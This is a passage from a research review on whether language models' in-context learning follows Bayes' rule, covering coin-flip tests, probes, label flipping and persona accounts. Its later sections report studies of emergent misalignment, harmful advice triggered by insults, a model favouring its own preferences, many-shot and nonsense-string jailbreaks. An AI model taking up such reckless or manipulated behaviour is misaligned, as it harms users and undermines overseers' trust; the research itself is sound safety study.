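- coin flips with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- short patient records in words, in which 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one have a new disease

The models were Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. For the coin and the normal distribution, the prompt listed 20, 50 or 100 data points, described as independent draws from one distribution. Each model then generated 200 continuations, either half as long or twice as long as the list.

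Two statistics summarised the continuations. T₁, the average of a continuation's first half minus the average of its second half, detects drift. T₂, the average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ)·zᵢ, compares how strongly an item is related to the next item and to a later one. A model that tends to repeat its last output would have a positive T₂. Both statistics should be close to zero for a Bayesian predictor, and the researchers ran one through the same procedure to find the range that chance would produce.

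Most models stayed within this range when they generated 25 coin flips after 50 observed ones, with GPT-4 the main exception. More of them fell outside it when they generated 100 flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after 100 observed ones, their output drifted steadily towards one side.

On the other data, models failed even in short continuations. After 100 numbers with a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed within 50 generated numbers, though models often passed when the true mean was 0. GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little. Their variance was only 0.71, whereas a Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 generates numbers with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

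Falck and colleagues also measured how fast uncertainty shrank with more data. In an ordinary Bayesian model, the width of the posterior falls in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many flips should halve it. They estimated θ from each continuation and measured the range covered by the middle half of the estimates. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came close to the Bayesian rate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain this. GPT-3.5 would need a strong prior near the true value to be that confident so early, and such a prior should also have made its uncertainty after many flips smaller than it was.

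Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Every Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data has the martingale property whatever its prior, so a model without the property can't be one. They allow for some error, since a trained network can only approximate the rule. If a model departs from the correct procedure with probability p at each step, it does so at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At p = 0.01 this is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100, so almost any approximate learner would fail the test on a long enough continuation. The drift in long runs of flips is therefore weak evidence, and the case against Bayesian learning depends mainly on the short runs of numbers and patient records. The numbers are also a harder test for a language model, because it has to write each one as several tokens.

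The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Xie and colleagues, because their ideal predictor is defined for text from a hidden Markov model and is itself somewhat sensitive to order. It is evidence against the simpler view that a model treats demonstrations as independent draws from one concept. That evidence may be strongest for assistants, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suspect that the tuning was responsible, though they had no two models that differed only in tuning. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 on similar synthetic data brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, but it still failed some of the tests.

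In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary task, multiple-choice questions about common sense. They had an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This drift violates the martingale property. Starting the prompt with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning the model to keep its forecasts consistent also reduced it. As Kim and colleagues point out, a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The average would also be stable if the model had begun to repeat whatever it answered first.

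The same requirement applies to a model that reasons about a question before answering. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes regressing the change in a model's belief on its starting belief. The slope should be zero, because a Bayesian cannot predict from its current belief which way the evidence will move it. If the slope is not zero, the model is partly responding to its own starting opinion.

### How close the forecasts come

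A model can fail an exact test of Bayesian updating and still forecast well. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measures the probabilities that several open models gave to "heads" and "tails". Before any flips, every model favoured heads. Base models generally gave heads a probability between 60% and 80%, whatever percentage of heads they were told the coin produced. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0 or 100.

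Actual flips had more effect. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B much closer to the true bias, although even 100 did not close the gap completely. In the cautious-adviser example, one instruction had as much effect as five demonstrations, but for these base models on the coin-flip task, nearly all the effect came from the demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mostly from poor priors and that their updates are broadly Bayesian.

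To study the updates, they gave the models 50 flips from a coin with 75% heads, followed by 50 from a coin with 25%. A Bayesian who believes in a single coin keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, and adds 1 to one of them after each flip. Gupta and colleagues fitted a modified rule that first multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ:

heads ← γ × heads + (1 if the flip was heads, otherwise 0)

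tails ← γ × tails + (1 if the flip was tails, otherwise 0)

forecast = heads / (heads + tails)

This is the ordinary Bayesian rule when γ = 1. A smaller γ makes old flips gradually lose their influence. The table shows the best-fitting γ for the three models fitted in both versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

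Discounts this large make the forecast depend strongly on the order of the observations. For example, with γ = 0.88, both counts starting at 1, and 7 heads in 10 flips, the forecast probability of heads is 0.55 if the heads come first and 0.79 if they come last. The exact Bayesian forecast is 0.67 in either order.

Discounting old flips can be reasonable. A learner who thought that the coin might change would also do it, and in this experiment the coin did change. The finding conflicts with Feder and Urbanke's expectation that a language model adapts to a change only as fast as a predictor that assumes no changes occur. Ten flips after the switch, such a predictor would on average still put the probability of heads at about 0.66, whereas the rule fitted to the Llama base model gives about 0.39. If models treat demonstrations as they treat coin flips, which nobody tested here, careful demonstrations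 placed after careless ones would take effect fairly quickly.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating, and ask how much they cost. They score forecasts by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the Bayesian forecasts are correct, a model's expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian forecast b and the model's forecast q. Averaged over the possible orders of the same data, this divergence splits into two parts:

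average of KL(b ‖ q for one order) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

Here q̄ is the average of the model's forecasts over all the orders, and J is the extra loss from using a single order instead of that average. In the example above, the forecasts of 0.55 and 0.79 average 0.67, which is almost exactly the Bayesian forecast. Although the two forecasts differ by 0.24, J is only about 0.05 bits per flip, which is small beside the 0.92 bits of uncertainty in the flip itself.

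The measured losses in forecast accuracy were also small. After 256 coin flips, the forecasts of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than the Bayesian ones. (The researchers mixed in a 1% uniform distribution, which limits the penalty for extreme forecasts.) But with that much data almost any sensible rule gives the same forecast, so the results with few examples are more informative. With four possible symbols and four observations, the smaller model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, which are the maximum-likelihood forecast. After 256 observations the difference was 0.001 bits.

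The martingale test could not have distinguished these two rules, since both pass it. But the comparison is a weak test, because the maximum-likelihood rule gives no probability to symbols that haven't appeared yet, and any rule that gives them some will look more Bayesian.

A regression task provides better evidence of Bayesian updating. The prompt listed pairs of numbers, and the model had to complete the last pair. Bayesian forecasts are less certain for inputs far from those observed, while forecasts from a fitted line with a fixed error are equally certain everywhere. The models' uncertainty varied with the input much as the Bayesian forecasts' did, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, and their forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the fitted line's in at least 85% of cases. The match was still far from exact. After four pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecast was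 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 1.43 bits from the fitted line's.

Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects largely to positional encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands in the prompt. When they restarted the position numbers at every demonstration, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21, and the loss rose only slightly. But the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 in a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning. A model therefore can't discard positions altogether, because some tasks depend on order. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, order made little practical difference. The 7-billion-parameter model got 359 questions wrong after averaging over 16 orders of the demonstrations, and it got 319 of those wrong in every order.

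Forecasts were worse when the evidence arrived during a conversation. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave 100 coin flips, one per message, to seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. At each step they compared the model's probability of heads with the Bayesian forecast, (1 + heads)/(2 + flips). The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger ones were often overconfident, moving towards 0 or 1 while the Bayesian forecast was still moderate. The prompt included running totals, so miscounting does not explain the errors. The format mattered for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by 26 percentage points on average with one flip per message, but by 15 with ten.

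The overconfidence may be partly due to the prompt, which asked the models to predict the next flip and to reply only with A or B. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess is always heads, so a model that is good at choosing answers should put nearly all its probability on heads. That probability would then reflect the model's choice of answer rather than its estimate of how likely heads is. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions do not directly reveal a model's beliefs.

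Another BayesBench task is closer to the inference that in-context alignment would require. The models received descriptions of four types of user and 50 ratings by one user, and had to infer that user's type and predict a further rating. The table shows how far the smallest and largest Llama models were from the Bayesian answer, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst possible).

| Model | User's type | Next rating |
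|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger model was better at inferring the type but worse at predicting the rating. Some gap from the Bayesian reference was unavoidable because the reference used more detailed information than the prompt contained, but this doesn't explain why the larger model's rating forecasts were worse. In a medical task, the strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true way of reporting symptoms, such as exaggerating or downplaying them. Even when patients reported accurately, however, the models misjudged 54% to 95% of urgent cases, often classing them as emergencies. A model may therefore correctly infer what kind of person it is dealing with and still not adjust its answer to fit.

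Language models can follow Bayes' rule much more closely when they work out the posterior explicitly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate the rule when they answer without reasoning. Some of their tests looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, someone betting on those probabilities would pay 1.1 for a pair of bets that returns 1. In a task about invented classes of protein, however, recent reasoning models computed the posterior exactly, and with code they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. The theory of in-context learning describes a different ability, so a model that can calculate a posterior on request does not necessarily use one when it picks up a tone or values from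 its prompt.

### Whether the network represents a posterior

Forecasts alone can't settle the claim about mechanism, as Feder and Urbanke cautioned about their own results. Wu (2026) argues on philosophical grounds in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that correct posterior predictions do not establish what a learner believes. To test the claim, researchers have to look inside the network and intervene on it.

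Chlon and colleagues studied how a network forecasts coin flips. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from the network's internal activity, and recovered the number of heads and the number of flips almost perfectly. They then copied the relevant part of the activity from a run on one sequence into a run on another. This moved the second run's forecast 85% to 88% of the way to the first's, while copying a random part of the same size had no such effect. The network evidently stores and uses the counts. But a rule that forecasts the observed frequency needs the same counts, so the experiment does not show that the network combines them with a prior.

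In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested for the posterior itself. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each round the assistant learns which flight the user preferred, so it can infer how much the user cares about each feature, and the correct posterior is easy to compute.

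Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B from earlier work by Linlu Qiu and colleagues. One version had learned to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistakes it makes when it has little evidence. The other had learned from the users' true choices. They asked in turn whether each model acts like the Bayesian assistant, represents the assistant's beliefs, uses those beliefs, and correctly computes its recommendation from them.

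| Test | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Divergence of decoded beliefs from the Bayesian ones before the last round (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy after researchers insert a different belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when the exact formula uses the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

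The advantage in the first row is unsurprising, because that row measures agreement with the assistant that one of the models had learned to imitate. But that model's behaviour was Bayesian in other ways. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to its accuracy. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last.

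For the second row, the researchers used probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user. For the third, they inserted activity that represented a particular preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The model trained on true choices scored close to 0.5, which is chance, so it seems to hold beliefs about the user that its recommendations hardly depend on. The last row supports this reading, because putting that model's decoded beliefs into the exact formula gave better recommendations than the model's own. For the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, the formula added almost nothing, so its remaining errors come mostly from its beliefs.

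Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that even this model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Inserting a belief at a single layer and token had no effect, so the researchers had to change eight layers and dozens of tokens at once. They could still decode the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. They also restricted which earlier tokens the model could draw on. Agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update round by round, as in the usual form of Bayes' rule, and to 0.68 when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. The model apparently does something closer to the second, spread over many tokens and layers.

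Before either kind of fine-tuning, Gemma agreed with the Bayesian assistant little more often than chance, and the probes found almost no trace of the relevant beliefs. Fine-tuning can therefore give a model a partly Bayesian mechanism for one task, but the experiment found no evidence that pretraining had already done so.

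## Whether models infer or imitate

Before fine-tuning, Gemma showed almost no sign of inferring a user's preferences, so a model that picks up a way of answering from examples in its prompt may only be imitating. But "imitation" can refer to different processes. A model might copy patterns in the prompt's text. It might infer what type of speaker wrote the examples and write as that speaker would. Or it might fit the examples by something like gradient descent, which trains a network by changing its weights in small steps to reduce its error.

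### Copying patterns

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. An attention head is a component of a transformer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads as attention heads that complete repeated sequences. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely.

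An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. In "the cat sat ... the cat", "sat" therefore records that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with that record and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), this takes two layers because "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common at first. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, so it is more than a store of memorised phrases.

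Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads that match similar items as well as identical ones account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 transformers, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, as induction heads formed. Architectural changes that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement appeared. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

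The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the mechanism in these models as more complex. The measure is also broad. Later tokens are easier to predict partly because names and topics recur, which has little to do with learning a task or a value from examples.

Copying and Bayesian inference can also coincide. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Edelman and colleagues in which transformers trained on Markov chains developed "statistical induction heads". These heads estimated the probability of each possible next token from what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and their estimates approached the correct posterior.

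### Writing as an inferred speaker

If a model infers who is speaking and then writes as that speaker, it is both imitating and following Bayes' rule. Its posterior predictive distribution, like the forecast in the cautious-adviser example, is an average of what each possible speaker would write, weighted by that speaker's posterior probability.

The mixture also becomes more consistent as the model writes, because the words it has already written become part of the evidence. After three demonstrations, the cautious adviser had a posterior of 0.39. If the model then recommends a doctor, the posterior rises to 0.39 × 0.9 / 0.47, or about 0.74, and the rest of the answer is likely to be cautious too.

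### Context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows how a prompt can have the same effect as a change of weights. In each layer of a transformer, attention gathers information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then processes the result. Let a be the vector that attention passes on for the last token when the prompt contains no examples, and a′ the vector when the prompt contains examples. The feedforward network first multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W.

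Suppose someone deletes the examples and wants to compensate by adding a matrix ΔW to the weights. The requirement is (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, and the smallest change that meets it is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. For example, let W be the single row (2, 1), with a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2). With the examples, the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and without them it is 2. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0). The new weights are (4, 1), which produce 4 without the examples.

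A calculation using this update is equivalent to the one the network performs, but the network never carries out the update itself. Dherin and colleagues extended the formula to several layers and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, derived updates for every position in the prompt and tested them on simple regression tasks.

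The update depends on the token the network is processing. If another token's vector changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the same weights must change by (0, 2) instead of (2, 0). So a prompt is not generally equivalent to one fine-tuned model, although Dherin and colleagues could approximate its effect with a single fixed update in a one-layer transformer.

Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of weight updates, which the researchers write as steps of gradient descent. They note that this is partly algebra, since any series of additions to the weights can take that form with a suitable choice of loss. They also have a stronger result: for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights, the update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied updates also pointed in much the same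 direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Zhou and colleagues' survey cites Deutch and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and Shen and colleagues, who objected that earlier studies relied on hand-made weights unlike those of real models.

Dherin and colleagues' equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it can't show what a model learns from its examples. The implied update might implement copying, Bayesian inference or something else. According to Zhou and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found transformers whose regression predictions resembled those of gradient descent or other standard methods, and approached the Bayesian predictions as the networks became larger and deeper.

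### What the accounts predict

The accounts overlap, so they are easiest to compare by what they predict when an experimenter changes the examples. The table gives a simple version of each account.

| Account | Wrong labels in the examples | Question on a new subject | Same text, presented as someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying patterns | The model reuses the labels and layout, right or wrong | Form carries over, and values only through close resemblance | Little change if the layout stays the same |
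| Inferring a speaker | Scattered errors matter little, consistent ones a lot | The speaker's traits carry over | Large change, because the text is no longer evidence about the speaker |
| Fitting by gradient descent | Answers worsen as more labels are wrong | Whatever the new question has in common with the examples carries over | No clear prediction |

### Wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels on the examples in a prompt with random ones. A typical prompt held 16 examples, such as sentences labelled with their sentiment. The researchers tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and used two ways of extracting an answer from each model.

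Random labels reduced performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models still did better than with no examples. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered the scores of several models by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

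The models given randomly labelled examples must have recognised the task and drawn on what they already knew about it, because a model that only copied the labels would have given random answers. This fits Xie and colleagues' theory, in which every token of an example, including the tokens of its question, is evidence about the task.

Consistently wrong labels are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model assigns some prior probability to each of two tasks, labelling sentiment correctly and labelling it the wrong way round, and a 95% probability to each label following the task's rule. Each wrong label multiplies the odds of the inverted task by 19 and each right label divides them by 19, so random labels roughly cancel out. But five wrong labels in a row multiply the odds by about 2.5 million, so 16 should outweigh even a prior of one in a million. When Min and colleagues made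 every label wrong, the small model MetaICL still kept 92% of the benefit of examples on classification. GPT-J lost more, but still did better than with no examples. Either the models gave the inverted task almost no prior probability, or they hardly used the pairing of inputs and labels as evidence. The second explanation is plausible for MetaICL, because its developers had trained it further on in-context learning, which Min and colleagues think led it to ignore the pairing.

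Later work found that labels matter more than this. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the test with Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models, and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Random labels almost always lowered this probability when the model could do the task at all. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. In some Falcon models, confidence fell while accuracy barely changed. One would expect this from a Bayesian learner, because random labels are evidence that the labels are unreliable but should not change which label is most probable.

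Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons for the different results. Min and colleagues measured only final answers, mostly used 16 examples, tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models were close to guessing anyway. The effect of random labels grew with the number of examples and with model size.

Llama 2 models also learned from examples alone to tell, better than chance, which of two researchers had written a private message. No model could have met this task in training, so in-context learning can involve more than recognising a familiar task. Yet when the examples contradicted a preference from pretraining, performance levelled off before the models fully adopted the new rule, whereas a Bayesian learner that gave the rule any nonzero prior probability would eventually adopt it. Extra instructions helped, but none of the prompts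 tested made the models adopt the rule fully.

A model's size and training affect how closely it follows examples that contradict the labels' usual meaning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers flipped the labels in the examples and scored the models against the true ones, so a model that fully followed the examples would score 0%. Large models could follow the flipped labels and score below chance, while small ones relied more on the labels' usual meaning. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

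*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar limit for small models. On two sets of film reviews, 52% to 53% of the models' answers matched the inverted labels, about what guessing would give. With only two labels, no answer can match both the true label and the inverted one, so the absence of such answers, which the paper emphasizes, is guaranteed.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability, although that training included no flipped labels. In Bayesian terms, instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the models' priors relative to the evidence in the prompt. If the same is true of values, a few demonstrations should shift a tuned assistant from its usual values less easily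 than they would a base model. However, a label is much simpler than an answer about values. The nearest equivalent of a wrong label is a question paired with the answer to a different question, which researchers have tried in assistant prompts.

### The persona selection model

The speaker-inference account makes its boldest predictions about new subjects. *The persona selection model* applies this account to tuned assistants. On this view, training an assistant to answer question x with y makes personas that would give that answer more probable and other personas less probable. One can then predict how an assistant will behave by asking what sort of character would have given the answers in its training and its prompt.

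Marks and colleagues support the model with several surprising results from fine-tuning. In one, a language model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A person who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code was no longer evidence of malice, and the effect disappeared.

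Other support comes from studies of models' internal activity. Chen and colleagues found directions in this activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding activity along one of these directions produced the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could all shift a model along the same directions, as one would expect if examples and training both select among personas. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

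In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona introduced during pretraining would shape the later assistant. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In a model with 3 billion parameters, adding reflections from the start of pretraining led to better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but adding them only at the end did not. The benefit shrank when later training used answers that did not match the persona. This supports the idea that an assistant inherits values from a persona learned during pretraining, provided that later training connects the two.

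A result from training on stories fits the persona selection model less well. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 stories, 100 of which had a helpful human character who gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A simple reading of the persona selection model would not predict this, because an author can invent a saboteur without being one, and the researchers say the result may conflict with the theory. Assistants also picked up habits more often from characters who resembled them, which suggests that similar speakers share internal representations, whether or not the language model treats them as the same persona.

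Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas explain everything. They discuss a test in which a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it dislikes. The message breaks off before the result, and the model continues it. In one example the model continued with the favourable result 88% of the time and the unfavourable one 1% of the time, while its base model usually treated the two as about equally likely. If the model were only predicting the user's text, its continuations shouldn't favour the assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues leave the explanation open. The assistant's traits may affect how the model writes other speakers, or the network may have acquired goals of its own that no persona accounts for.

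The theory is also hard to refute. It can explain why strings of near-nonsense make an assistant comply with harmful requests by supposing that the network is still portraying the assistant, but badly. This may be right, but almost any odd behaviour could be explained the same way.

### The same text under different framing

Examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment without changing the model's weights. *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) found that a few bad answers on a narrow subject could worsen a model's answers on unrelated subjects, and that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect. Afonin and colleagues explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context.

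Their prompts both exposed the model to harmful text and invited it to continue in the same way. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, and presented them as demonstrations or as documents to consult. The demonstrations included the users' questions and ended with an open space for the next response. The documents contained the same answers word for word, without the questions. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of answers per subject, and asked the model 64 questions after each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and the researchers counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

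| Subject of the bad advice | As demonstrations | As documents |
|---|---|---|
| Money, all 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Money, 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports, all 64 questions | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Extreme sports, 35 unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The gap was 30 points for money and 32 for sports, and all ten sets of answers showed it in both cases. It was nearly as large on questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. People who judged 320 of the responses without knowing which condition they came from found almost the same rates as the model judge. The gap also appeared with new questions and four different prompt layouts.

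A further experiment used one set of financial answers and varied the presentation step by step.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The log, with a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
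| Documents, with a request to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |

These results are hard to explain by copying alone. The negative examples kept the question-and-answer layout and all the harmful text, yet had no effect. The bad advice also influenced responses on subjects where the prompt contained nothing to copy. The model might loosely copy a reckless attitude, but something other than copying would have to determine when it does so.

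The gradient descent explanation has a similar problem. It might explain why documents without questions have less effect than demonstrations, but it doesn't explain the effect of the negative examples, which contained complete pairs of questions and answers. Dherin and colleagues' equivalence would hold in every condition, with a different implied update for each, but it doesn't predict which updates would be harmful.

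Speaker inference explains the main contrast well. A reckless answer given as a demonstration is evidence about whoever writes the next answer, but the same words in a document are evidence about somebody else. In terms of the cautious-adviser example, a demonstration might multiply the odds of a reckless speaker by four, while a document barely changes them.

But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following predicts much the same pattern, since a model that follows instructions should produce harm when asked to continue in a harmful manner but not when asked to continue in a safe one. When they replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of equal length, misaligned responses to the request to continue fell from 54% to zero, as both explanations predict. In a separate test with requests to continue, a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence cut misaligned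 responses from 40–56% to zero.

One result favours instruction following over a simple persona account. Liu and colleagues placed the bad answers in a real conversation history as the assistant's own earlier replies, which should be the most direct evidence of what the assistant is like. Yet without a request to continue, at most 4.8% of Gemini's responses were misaligned. A strong prior for the usual assistant persona, learned in tuning, could explain the low rate, but that prior did not prevent eight demonstrations from having an effect.

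With a request to continue, the source of the text mattered for one model and not for the other.

| Model and subject | Assistant's earlier replies | Output of a software tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, money | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, money | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Grok behaved as speaker inference would predict, because a tool's output is weak evidence of the assistant's character. Gemini followed the request whatever the source. Grok's difference between sources was large, but it was based on three sets of answers and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

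Many models showed no reaction to the demonstrations, though Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses 11% of the time after the financial ones, and Kimi K2.5 less than 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues tested these three with only 32 responses per condition, too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. Open-weight, instruction-tuned Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

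Some models may resist because they have a strong prior for the usual assistant. If so, more demonstrations should eventually overcome the prior, as they do in many-shot jailbreaks. But in Gemini, the rate of misaligned responses fell from about 40% with two to eight financial demonstrations to 9% with 32 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The test used only one collection of examples, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt may be responsible. A long series of reckless answers might also be evidence of something else, such as an attempt to manipulate the assistant, which a well-trained assistant would refuse to go along with.

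## Making a base model act as an assistant with a few examples

Unlike a tuned assistant, a base model doesn't start with a strong prior for one way of behaving. It can continue a text as a forum user, a novelist or a lawyer. If it infers the speaker from the prompt, a few examples of an assistant's replies should be enough to make it write like one. In 2023, two papers reported that such prompts made base models perform nearly as well as tuned ones, and sometimes better. A broader test in 2024 found that this held mainly for the models in the original experiments.

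### Examples retrieved for each question

Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, chose new examples for each test question from a pool of 9,716 prompts. The prompts came from a public collection, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. A search program found the prompts most similar to the test question and placed them, with their answers, before it. On average, 9.4 examples fitted in the prompt. GPT-4 then compared the resulting answers to 300 test questions with those of text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI.

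| Model with 13 billion parameters | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base Llama 2, no examples | 11.4% |
| Base Llama 2, random examples | 62.9% |
| Base Llama 2, retrieved examples | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 as tuned by Meta | 84.1% |

The retrieved examples raised the base model's win rate sevenfold. But random examples from the same pool produced about three quarters of the gain, so most of the improvement did not depend on the examples' subject. The examples showed the model that a question is followed by an answer, and what a ChatGPT-style answer looks like. The gap between the base model and Meta's tuned model was larger when each was compared with ChatGPT itself. The base model with retrieved examples won or drew 38% of these comparisons, and the tuned model 58%.

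Han also had base models respond to a user who asked for a brutal insult with swearing. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters sometimes declined politely and sometimes complied. Two of the five closest examples in the prompt contained refusals, and the other three contained ordinary answers to harmless requests. Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency. A posterior divided between two types of speaker would also produce inconsistent answers, because some would come from one type and some from the other.

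### Where tuned and base models differ

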